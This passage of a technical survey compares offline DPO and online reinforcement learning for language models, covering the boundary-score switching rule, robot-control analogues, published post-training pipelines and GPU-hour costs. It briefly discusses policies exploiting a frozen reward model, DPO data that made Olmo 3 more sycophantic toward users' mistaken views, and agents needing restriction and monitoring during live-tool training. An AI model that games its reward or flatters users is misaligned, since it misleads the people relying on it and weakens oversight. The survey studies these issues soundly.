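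Some methods try to improve the reward model without going back to the judge. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it on the policy's own responses with a self-supervised objective, which needs no new labels. Such training may make the scores more consistent. But if people dislike a new kind of response and no comparison shows this, the reward model can't learn it from the policy's samples alone.

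A frozen reward model doesn't always fail, particularly in a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on questions with known answers, using a judge model's estimate that an answer was correct as the reward. The judge model never saw the answer key, which made it possible to check the reward on all 25,600 responses in a run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy hadn't learned to exploit the reward. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs also improved greatly against a frozen reward model. Divergence is worth measuring during training, and its absence is a good reason to spend less on judgments.

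A developer can run the same test before moving from offline to online training. The offline policy writes two responses to each of several hundred new prompts, and the trusted judge picks the better one. The developer then compares the reward model's accuracy on these pairs with its accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop. If accuracy has fallen close to chance and the judge can still tell the responses apart, the reward model needs retraining before the online stage. Good accuracy on this test applies only to the policy's current responses, so the developer must repeat it as the policy changes.

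## Does the model now write better responses than the dataset holds?

Developers can compare a model's new responses with those in the dataset, and start training on the new ones once those win more than half of the comparisons. *Diversity First, Quality Later* (Sun, Li and Hu, 2025) proposed this rule and tested it with DPO on five models. The rule picked the better source of training pairs in 14 of 15 comparisons. But only one of the models crossed the threshold during training, so there is little evidence that the rule finds the right time to switch.

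### Two stages of preference learning

Some developers train a model on its own responses from the start, while others begin with a public dataset. Sun and colleagues found no clear guidance on which to choose, and suggest the better choice changes as the model improves.

In the first stage, called preference injection, the model rarely writes a good response. Asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", one starting model answered only "Red". A judge can hardly rank two answers like that, so the model learns more from varied responses that other models wrote. In the second stage, preference fine-tuning, the model often writes good responses. It then learns more from high-quality pairs, which its own responses can provide, than from varied ones.

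The stage depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model. The same model can be in the first stage with a dataset of excellent responses and in the second with a dataset of poor ones.

### The boundary score

The test runs before each round of training:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset.
2. A preference model compares each of them with each of the dataset's two responses to that prompt, which makes four comparisons.
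3. After repeating this for many prompts, the developer counts the policy's wins, $V_{\text{on}}$, and the dataset's wins, $V_{\text{off}}$.
4. If the dataset has more wins, the next round uses the dataset's pairs. Otherwise it uses pairs of the policy's own responses.

The boundary score is the policy's share of the wins:

$$\text{boundary score}=\frac{V_{\text{on}}}{V_{\text{on}}+V_{\text{off}}}$$

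With 100 prompts there are 400 comparisons. If the policy wins 248 of them, the score is 0.62, and the rule recommends the policy's own responses.

Sun and colleagues print this formula with $V_{\text{off}}$ in the numerator, which must be a mistake. They take a score below 0.5 to mean that the model is in the first stage, where their algorithm requires the dataset to win more often. Under the printed formula, such a score would mean the opposite, and their weakest models would beat the dataset most easily.

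The four comparisons for a prompt share responses, so they carry less information than four independent ones. In the example, the standard error is between 2.4 and 4.9 percentage points. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 prompts, which lowers it to at most about one point. They put the overhead at 3.2% of one pass through the training data. That is close to the ratio of 2,000 prompts to the 61,135 in the training set, so it is probably only a rough guide to the compute.

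### Two rounds of training

The main experiment used three models and the UltraFeedback dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training at Meta. Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, had only had supervised fine-tuning. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs, including those that came with the dataset.

Each model went through two rounds of DPO. Each round used either pairs from the dataset or pairs of the model's own responses, and every combination was tried. When a round used the model's own responses, the model generated them all at the start of that round, so this was iterative DPO rather than fully online training. PairRM stayed fixed throughout, so the second round added new responses but no new human judgments. The gains below are in points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.

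| Model | Previous round | Boundary score | Gain from dataset pairs | Gain from its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.62 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Dataset pairs | 0.66 | 0.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Its own pairs | 0.69 | 2.3 | 10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 0.40 | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | Dataset pairs | 0.66 | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Its own pairs | 0.58 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
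| Phi-2 | None | 0.23 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 | Dataset pairs | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2 | Its own pairs | 0.23 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Llama-3-8B always gained more from pairs of its own responses than from the dataset's pairs, as expected from its scores. Two rounds of training on its own pairs raised it from 24.6% to 44.5%, while a round on the dataset followed by one on its own pairs raised it to 40.6%. A developer who starts every model on a public dataset would therefore have gotten a weaker result with this one.

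For Zephyr, the order mattered much more. Training on the dataset and then on its own pairs raised its win rate from 8.1% to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% after two rounds on the dataset and 19.2% after two rounds on its own pairs. The plateau condition would have kept Zephyr on the dataset after the first round, because a second dataset round still added 3 points. The boundary score indicated a switch to its own pairs, which added four times as much.

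Zephyr is also the only model whose score crossed 0.5, so the case for two successive stages depends on it. Its results have another explanation, though. The second dataset round seems to have reused the pairs from the first, whereas the model's own pairs were new. When Zephyr trained on its own pairs first, the dataset was still new to it in the second round and added 8.5 points instead of 3. Some of the apparent change of stage may therefore occur because pairs help less once the model has seen them. Using a different half of the dataset in each round would test this.

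Two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, scored between 0.22 and 0.47 at every stage, and the dataset was the better source each time. Neither model's win rate rose above 10%. Qwen scored 0.35 before its first round, then gained 1.8 points when trained on the dataset and lost 0.6 when trained on its own pairs. In its first round, Pythia lost 0.5 points even with the dataset, and 0.8 with its own pairs.

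Most of these differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so at win rates near 5% the standard error of a difference between two models is about one point, and Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs. The dataset did better in all nine DPO comparisons with Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, which would be unlikely by chance alone, but never by more than 2.4 points. These comparisons mainly show that weak models learn little from their own responses, and they provide little evidence about where the threshold should be.

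### Is it diversity, quality or authorship?

UltraFeedback's responses differ from a model's own in several ways at once. To separate these differences, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs of responses that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to the same prompts. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but both responses in each pair came from the same model, as in Zephyr's own pairs.

| Source of Zephyr's training pairs | Gain in the first round | Gain in the second round, after dataset pairs |
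|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

After correcting for length, GPT-4 preferred a randomly chosen Llama response to the winning UltraFeedback response 59% of the time, so the Llama pairs were of higher quality. Sun and colleagues measured diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities a model assigns to the two responses in a pair. This difference varied widely for UltraFeedback and stayed near zero for the Llama pairs. In the first round, the more diverse UltraFeedback pairs helped Zephyr more than twice as much as the higher-quality Llama pairs, but in the second round the Llama pairs helped more.

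Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own produced almost the same gain, which is good evidence that authorship alone doesn't explain the first round. It is less clear whether diversity does. The measure captures contrast within a pair, not variety across the dataset, and a pair with little contrast may give the judge nothing useful to label. That could also reconcile the result with Pan and colleagues' finding that the winner's quality matters more than its lead over the loser. Their pairs came from five ranked responses, so even the closest pairs may have differed more than two samples from the same model do.

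Who wrote the responses does seem to matter in the second round. Llama still wrote better responses at that point, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 24.6% to Zephyr's 20.8%, yet Zephyr gained 4 points more from its own responses than from Llama's. This agrees with the claim in *CROCO* that where responses come from matters more than their quality.

### Where the rule went wrong

The rule failed once with DPO. After a round on its own pairs, Zephyr scored 0.58, but it then gained 5.5 points from its own pairs and 8.5 from the dataset. With 2,000 prompts, sampling error doesn't explain a score this far above 0.5. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the low quality of Zephyr's responses, which GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's only 46% of the time.

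PairRM and GPT-4 may disagree, but the two percentages also measure different things. The boundary score compares the policy's responses with both responses in a dataset pair, whereas the GPT-4 check compared them only with the winning response and corrected for length. A policy that beat 70% of the losing responses and 46% of the winning ones would have a boundary score of 0.58 even if the two judges agreed completely.

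Since DPO trains the model towards the winners, it may be better to compare the policy's responses only with them. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama's responses beat the winners 59% of the time and Zephyr's 46%, so this stricter test would have led to the right choice in both cases. Two cases are far too few to establish a rule, but the change would take no extra work.

Another problem is that PairRM both labelled the training pairs and computed the boundary score, so training a policy towards PairRM's preferences raises the policy's score even where PairRM is wrong. Zephyr's score rose from 0.40 to 0.58 after one round of training on its own pairs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that with a weak or biased preference model, the boundary will reflect that model's preferences and may not reflect people's. GPT-4 judged the final win rates, so those gains don't depend on PairRM's scores.

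A developer can avoid the problem by having the trusted judge make the comparisons. With 400 prompts and one comparison for each, the standard error near 0.5 is 0.025, which is small enough to distinguish a score like Llama's 0.62 from 0.5, but not a score like 0.53.

The worst failure came with another loss, SLiC-HF, which stops pushing the two responses in a pair apart once the gap is wide enough. The rule again picked the better source in eight of nine comparisons, although one of these was nearly a tie. But after a dataset round, Llama-3-8B had a boundary score of 0.66, and training on its own pairs then cut its win rate by 16.2 points, from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues report a drop of 11.9 points because they measure from the original model. With DPO, the same sequence had added 12.8 points. They suspect a difference between the two losses but don't identify it. The boundary score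 compares responses written before training, so it can't show whether the training itself will be unstable.

### What the proof assumes

Sun and colleagues also derive the rule from theory. They imagine an ideal writer, $\pi_G$, whose probabilities match the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

If the judge prefers response A to response B three times out of four, the ideal writer produces A three times as often as B. Sun and colleagues argue that training pairs should come from whichever source, the policy or the dataset, more closely resembles this writer. Nobody can compute the ideal writer's probabilities, so for each source they check how often the judge prefers whichever of two responses that source is more likely to produce.

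The last step assumes that each source is always more likely to write its own response than the other source's. The policy then agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's response, and the measure becomes the boundary score.

This assumption is reasonable for the policy, which gave its own response the higher probability in 84% to 97% of comparisons across nine checkpoints. Nobody can check it for the dataset, because UltraFeedback's responses came from many models and there is no single distribution to examine. The definition of the ideal writer also requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

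The other steps are weaker. Two distributions can agree on every ranking and still differ, but Sun and colleagues treat full agreement as sufficient to show that they are the same. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time. A source that writes A 51% of the time and B 49% ranks them in the same order as the ideal writer, but the ideal writer would produce A 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that pairs from a source closer to the ideal writer make DPO more effective. They do prove that no finite dataset can guarantee the best possible policy.

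The derivation doesn't measure diversity or require the model in training to have written the responses, so it applies equally to a choice between UltraFeedback and Llama's responses. Given GPT-4's verdicts, it implies that the untrained Zephyr should train on Llama's responses, but Zephyr gained less than half as much from them as from UltraFeedback. The control experiment that supports the two stages is therefore also a counterexample to the theory behind the boundary score.

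### How far the threshold carries over

UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote better responses than the dataset's before any further training. More capable models would probably pass the test easily, so their developers would learn little from it. The result is less predictable when a stronger model wrote the dataset's responses.

In that case, however, a team waiting for a score above 0.5 might never see one. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning still improved models that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and had presumably not overtaken R1. Their reinforcement learning used an answer check, so the results don't test DPO directly, but they suggest that a model can benefit from training on its own responses even when the dataset's are better.

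The rule also offers only two choices, although Li and Khashabi got their best results by mixing the two sources. In the ICLR 2026 version of *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun and colleagues mention gradual blending as a possible improvement but leave it to future research.

### The same comparison outside language models

Researchers who train robot-control software have a similar problem. They often train a policy on recorded attempts at a task and then let it practise, but a method that works well on one task can fail on another. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) try to predict which method will work by comparing the average reward of the starting policy with that of the recorded attempts.

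If the policy is clearly better than the offline data, the recommended methods protect what it has learned and drop that data. If the data is clearly better, the recommended methods replay it alongside the policy's new attempts. If the two are about equal, neither approach should have much advantage.

A policy trained offline can perform much better or much worse than the data it learned from. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, the recorded attempts averaged 0.15 on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance, and a policy trained on them with one offline method scored 1.00. In a task where a robot hand moves an object, every recorded attempt succeeded, but a policy trained with the same method succeeded about 1% of the time.

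Li and colleagues combined 21 task-dataset pairs with three offline training methods and ran each of the 63 resulting settings ten times. In each setting, they compared the better of two methods that protect the policy with the better of two that replay the recordings.

| Which was better at the start | Settings | Prediction correct | Partly wrong | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
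| About equal | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| The recordings | 23 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 63 | 45 | 15 | 3 |

"Partly wrong" means the rule predicted a winner where there was no clear difference, or no difference where there was one. The rule was correct in 71% of settings, compared with 43% for always predicting that protecting the policy would win. It works best when the gap between starting points is wide. Most of its predictions were wrong in the eight settings with nearly equal starting points, though the two approaches ended less than 0.1 apart in six of them.

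The accuracy of the predictions also depends on what counts as "about equal", for which Li and colleagues used a margin of 0.05. With no margin, 46 predictions were correct and 5 were the opposite of the actual result. With a margin of 0.1, 37 were correct and 2 were the opposite. Replacing the measured rewards with the critic's estimates lowered the accuracy to 51%, and 30% of the predictions were the opposite of the actual result.

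Part of the explanation for these results doesn't apply to language models. When the recordings were much better than the policy, training without them made the critic's errors on the old data grow very large. DPO and GRPO have no critic, so they can't fail in this way. In both fields, however, a policy may still learn a lot from a dataset whose average quality is below its own, if the dataset contains a few excellent examples.

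All of Li and colleagues' policies moved to online training, and the methods differed in what they kept from offline training. The results therefore don't show when to start online training, but they do bear on whether to keep using the old dataset once the model is learning from its own attempts.

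## How do published pipelines order the stages, and what does the online stage cost?

Developers who use both DPO and online reinforcement learning usually run DPO first and follow a fixed sequence of stages. They often explain the sequence, but none of the published pipelines below includes a measurement for deciding when to switch. The online stage can take far more compute than DPO. For the largest reasoning model in the open Olmo 3 family, it took 145 times as many GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). One research group reversed the order and used a short online run to produce data for offline DPO. It reports better results with less compute than its fully online baseline, but that baseline was weak.

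### Which stage comes first?

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines how developers have trained well-known models since 2022. The table is based on these outlines, except for the Llama 4 entry, which is based on Meta's announcement.

| Model | Date | Stages of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
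| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on selected responses, reinforcement learning |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Olmo 3 Think | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | SFT on text, reinforcement learning on text and images |
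| MiMo Flash v2 | January 2026 | SFT, training of about six specialists, distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Training of more than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | SFT, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
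| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Reinforcement learning of three specialists, SFT on their responses, reinforcement learning |

Llama 3 was trained in rounds of SFT and DPO, without online reinforcement learning. In each round, the model wrote several responses to every prompt, a reward model selected the best for SFT, and DPO followed. The next round began with the best models so far, which makes this a form of iterative DPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

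Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, helped establish the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the institute kept for Olmo 3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues argue in *Olmo 3* (2025) that DPO extends the model's reasoning beyond what SFT can achieve and prepares it for reinforcement learning. They also found that reinforcement learning worked better when it started from the DPO model than from the SFT model. This is a good reason to include a DPO stage, but it doesn't show how long that stage should last.

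The Olmo 3 team used benchmarks to help choose which checkpoint to take to the next stage, but practical limits seem to have set much of the timetable. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team tried four SFT learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging checkpoints. A set of DPO runs with different learning rates took about 18 hours. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. Online training had not plateaued by the first release, since the team then continued its best run for another 21 days and got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think.

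Some of Olmo 3's preference data came from other models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 pairs combined a winning response from Qwen3-32B with a losing one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model was more than twice as likely to go along with a user's mistaken view (sycophantic agreement), and the rate stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less of this behaviour than training on the Qwen pairs alone. An online stage that rewards correct answers may not fix such a fault, because its checks don't measure it.

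Meta put DPO after online reinforcement learning for Llama 4. In its announcement, Meta said that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, which limits exploration during the online stage and lowers accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta therefore removed more than half of its SFT data because it was too easy, ran the online stage, and finished with a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality. Zhu and colleagues also worried that long SFT could make a policy too narrow. Meta's announcement gives no threshold for ending either stage.

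None of the outlines for the 2026 models includes DPO, though outlines this short may omit it, particularly from the training of specialists. MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra instead use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train separate models for fields such as mathematics and programming. A single student model then responds to prompts from every field, and training reduces

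$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

where the teacher is the specialist in the relevant field. The student's own responses supply the average in this KL divergence, so the data are on-policy. The teacher also provides a signal for every token, whereas an answer check gives one score to the whole response. Nemotron 3 Ultra updates its teachers between the two rounds, so the second round has newer judgments as well as newer responses.

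Lambert and Timbers give two reasons why this method of training separate specialists has spread. A single reinforcement learning run on mathematics, code and agentic tasks eventually improves one ability while weakening another, and separate teams can train specialists in parallel. These are good reasons for the design, but they don't determine when each specialist has had enough training.

### A short online run before offline DPO

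Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, use online training only to produce data. Their method has three stages:

1. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, they run GRPO for $K$ updates, with two responses to each prompt.
2. They freeze the resulting policy and have it write eight answers to each of 1,500 maths problems. If a problem has both right and wrong answers, they pair a random right answer with a random wrong one.
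3. They train a fresh copy of the original model on these pairs, using three passes of ordinary DPO.

The final model starts from a fresh copy rather than from the first-stage policy, so it has had no online training. In Llama 4's pipeline, by contrast, DPO continued from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Using a fresh copy makes the experiment cleaner, because any benefit from the online stage must come through the data.

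They tried six values of $K$ with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores are percentages on MATH-500, averaged over five random seeds.

| Training | Qwen score | Qwen GPU-hours | Llama score | Llama GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| DPO, $K=0$ | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| DPO, $K=150$ | 62.4 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| DPO, $K=300$ | 59.2 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 7.8 |
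| DPO, $K=500$ | 58.5 | 10.4 | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| DPO, $K=700$ | 56.4 | 14.5 | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| DPO, $K=1{,}000$ | 57.6 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 21.8 |
| GRPO only, 1,000 updates, 2 responses | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| GRPO only, 1,000 updates, 4 responses | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

With Qwen, the best result came after 150 GRPO updates and beat the two-response GRPO run by 10.8 points. With Llama, it came after 500 updates and the lead was 3.3 points. Scores on GSM8K barely changed for either model.

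The saving in compute is less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports a roughly fourfold saving for Qwen, but 3.8 and 26.6 GPU-hours imply a sevenfold one. The run with $K=1{,}000$ includes sampling and DPO as well as 1,000 GRPO updates, yet it appears to have taken less time than 1,000 GRPO updates alone. Judging by the difference between the $K=0$ and $K=1{,}000$ rows, those updates took 18.6 GPU-hours, which would make the saving about fivefold.

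A bigger problem is that the GRPO baseline was weak. GRPO improved Qwen by only 2.5 points in 1,000 updates, while offline DPO without warm-up improved it by 7.1. Verma and Ravindran suspect the cause was GRPO's limit of 384 tokens per response, which cut off some correct solutions before they reached an answer, so the checker marked them wrong. Answers in the DPO dataset could run to 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama. They also acknowledge that GRPO typically uses 16 responses per prompt, and that better settings might narrow the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short warm-up followed by DPO can match a well-tuned online run.

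Comparing the DPO runs is more informative, since they differ mainly in which policy wrote the answers. For Qwen, 150 warm-up updates added 6.2 points to offline DPO. For Llama, the same warm-up lowered the score slightly, and the best result was only 2.3 points above DPO with no warm-up. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best $K$ using the test scores they report.

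Their explanation is that a moderate warm-up produces more informative pairs. The share of problems with both right and wrong answers stayed between 45% and 47% at every $K$, so the number of pairs can't explain the result. They looked instead at the share of these problems with three to five right answers out of eight, which rose from 33.9% to 36.3% after 150 updates and was lower at every later checkpoint. But its reported correlation with the final score was only 0.37 over six values of $K$, which could easily be chance. A simpler explanation for Llama is that warm-up made its answers easier for the checker to read. About 30% of them were initially in a form the checker couldn't read, so some correct solutions ended up as the losers in their pairs.

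Two other changes increased the number of useful problems without online training. Replacing the hardest problems with easier ones raised the share of problems with mixed results from 26% to 47%. Increasing the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3, which makes answers less predictable, raised it from 23% to 47%. Developers could try both before running a warm-up.

Verma and Ravindran recommend ending the warm-up when the mixture of right and wrong answers becomes less even. Developers can measure this, whereas the released models used fixed schedules. However, they chose their values of $K$ in advance and didn't test the rule.

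### The handover between stages

When a policy moves from DPO to online training, developers have to choose the reference model for the new KL penalty. The formula for the optimal policy shows why this matters. Suppose DPO reaches the best policy for a reward $r_1$ with penalty $\beta_1$, and the online stage has a reward $r_2$ with penalty $\beta_2$. If the DPO model becomes the new reference, the best policy after both stages is

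$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

If the SFT model remains the reference, the term with $r_1$ disappears. Online training would then eventually undo anything DPO had taught that the new reward doesn't also encourage. For example, if DPO taught the model to be concise and the online stage rewards only correct answers, making the DPO model the reference helps keep the answers concise. Real runs stop well before the optimum, so some of what DPO taught may remain whichever model is the reference.

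Using the DPO model as the reference also lets the policy move further from the SFT model. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, DPO with $\beta=1$ moves them to 73% and 27%. If online training then uses the same reward and penalty, the best policy gives them 88% and 12% when the reference is the DPO model, but still 73% and 27% when it is the SFT model. Changing the reference here has the same effect as halving the penalty, so the policy may more easily exploit a reward model that was safe with the old reference. Some online runs have no KL penalty, and then DPO affects the run only through the starting weights.

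Developers must also decide whether to keep using the offline data in the online stage. Olmo 3 has separate datasets for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so its online stage doesn't use the preference pairs. Li and Khashabi got good results by mixing preference pairs from other sources with the model's own, but they fixed the mixture before training.

Research on robot control shows that performance can drop when the old data is suddenly removed. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) trained policies offline for six simulated tasks, such as crossing a maze, operating kitchen appliances and turning a pen with a robot hand, then trained them online for 400,000 steps. They measured how far the success rate fell below its starting value during the first 100,000 online steps.

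With conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard offline method, the average success rate was 0.41 at the start of online training and then fell by 0.385, so the policies temporarily lost almost all they had learned. Mixing recorded attempts into the online batches usually prevented this drop. Neither letting the offline policy collect new attempts before the first update nor slowing the critic's changes reliably prevented it.

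Cho and colleagues instead added a KL penalty towards the offline policy and gradually removed it:

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\max\!\Big(1-\frac{t}{T},\,0\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the number of online steps and $T$ is the step at which the penalty reaches zero, between 40,000 and 160,000 depending on the task. The average drop shrank to 0.117, and the average success rate after 400,000 steps was 0.96, compared with 0.62 for CQL. Keeping the penalty at full strength also reduced the early drop but could limit later progress. The penalty mattered most when the offline policy was already good, since its performance could fall further.

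The comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR, because the researchers chose its settings separately for each task. ANCHOR is also not a study of preference learning in language models. Its policies depend on a critic, which DPO and GRPO don't have, and part of the argument for the penalty is that the critic's estimates are more reliable near the offline policy. A reward model has a similar limitation, so a KL penalty that starts strong and fades might also help a language model switch from offline to online training, though this would need a separate test.

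### GPU-hours for DPO and reinforcement learning

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the compute used at each stage, measured for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes and includes Think models, which reason at length before answering, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The table gives GPU-hours for the final runs.

| Model | DPO | Generating responses for reinforcement learning | Updating the policy | Reinforcement learning divided by DPO |
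|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,305 | 472 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 68,500 | 27,400 | 145 |

Ettinger and colleagues price Olmo 3's training at $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the DPO run for the 32B Think model cost about $1,300, and the online reinforcement learning stage cost about $192,000. Pretraining cost far more, about $2.1 million for 1.05 million GPU-hours.

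The difference between the Think and Instruct models comes mainly from the amount of text. The number of tokens a run generates is roughly updates × prompts per update × responses per prompt × average response length. The Think models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. During reinforcement learning, the trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens for 32B Think and 564 million for 32B Instruct.

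The GPUs that updated the policy were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new responses, even though the team used asynchronous training and sent new weights to the generating GPUs mid-response. Adding more GPUs for generation only partly helps, since a few very long responses can still hold up a batch. Generation accounted for 87% of the energy used in DPO and reinforcement learning for 32B Think.

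Reinforcement learning improved scores over the DPO models by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests. Morrison and colleagues argue that these gains justify the resources used because the earlier stages couldn't achieve them alone. But they didn't test what DPO could do with similar resources, so the ratio of 145 compares the two stages as the team ran them, with very different amounts of data.

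The DPO figures also exclude the compute used to produce DPO's training data. The team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on older, less powerful chips to generate data for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't report DPO's share. Offline training does less generation during the run partly because that work was done earlier, though several projects can reuse the same dataset.

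Including experiments and failed attempts, Olmo 3 used 67,269 GPU-hours for DPO and about 1.41 million for reinforcement learning, which is 21 times as many. For the final runs alone, reinforcement learning used 59 times as many. Because a DPO run takes relatively little compute, the team tried many versions, and experiments made up 97% of its DPO compute. Experiments also made up over 91% of the compute for reinforcement learning. A developer who budgets compute for only one successful online run will therefore probably budget far too little.

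The balance of compute between generation and training depends on the task. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation, or 16 for generation when they combined maths and chat. Olmo's 32B Think run used two and a half times as many GPU-hours for generation as for training. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a smaller model and didn't ask it for a long separate reasoning stage, so its responses were probably much shorter. In their semi-online runs, the generating model stays fixed for several updates, so developers can generate all the responses for those updates in parallel.

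Agents that operate software need computers to practise on as well as GPUs. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes training with 2,000 virtual machines in parallel. A run of 1,000 updates took about five days and 23,040 GPU-hours for a 35-billion-parameter model, and 61,440 GPU-hours for a 397-billion-parameter model. Here too, attempts at the tasks took most of the time, and the GPUs that updated the policy were idle for much of it.

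### Scoring the responses and keeping the system running

Every new response also needs a score. A run of 1,500 updates, with 32 prompts per update and 8 responses to each, needs 384,000 scores. For people scoring one response a minute, that is 6,400 hours of work. A reward model is much faster and usually takes less time than generation, because it processes a finished response in one pass, while the policy has to generate it token by token. A judge that writes a critique before scoring loses much of this advantage.

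With a reward model, people do most of the judging before the run, but developers may need new judgments as the policy changes. Even with the largest saving Ye and Benton got from retraining their graders, about twentyfold, a run of this size would need 320 hours of human judgment.

Online training also needs more engineering than DPO, which can read its pairs from a file. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one group of machines that updates the policy and a larger group that generates responses. The generating machines continually send finished responses to the first group and receive new weights from it. After each weight update, they must recompute their stored calculations for text they have already processed. Separate services run code, check maths answers and grade free-form text with a judge model.

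Faults in these services can damage the training signal. For example, if a code-testing machine crashes, the system could record the missing result as a wrong answer and penalise a good response. Mellum2's system therefore retries after such failures, but gives a zero when the response itself cannot be scored. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division between GPUs for training, GPUs for generation and isolated machines for agent tasks, so developers can expand each part separately.

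Isolation also protects systems outside the training run. *CUA-Gym* starts each attempt from a saved copy of a virtual machine and restores a clean copy afterwards, so files that an agent deletes don't affect the next attempt. But restoring the machine can't undo a message the agent has sent or a change it has made on someone else's server. Developers who train agents with live tools therefore have to restrict and monitor what the agents can reach. DPO on a saved dataset doesn't need these safeguards.
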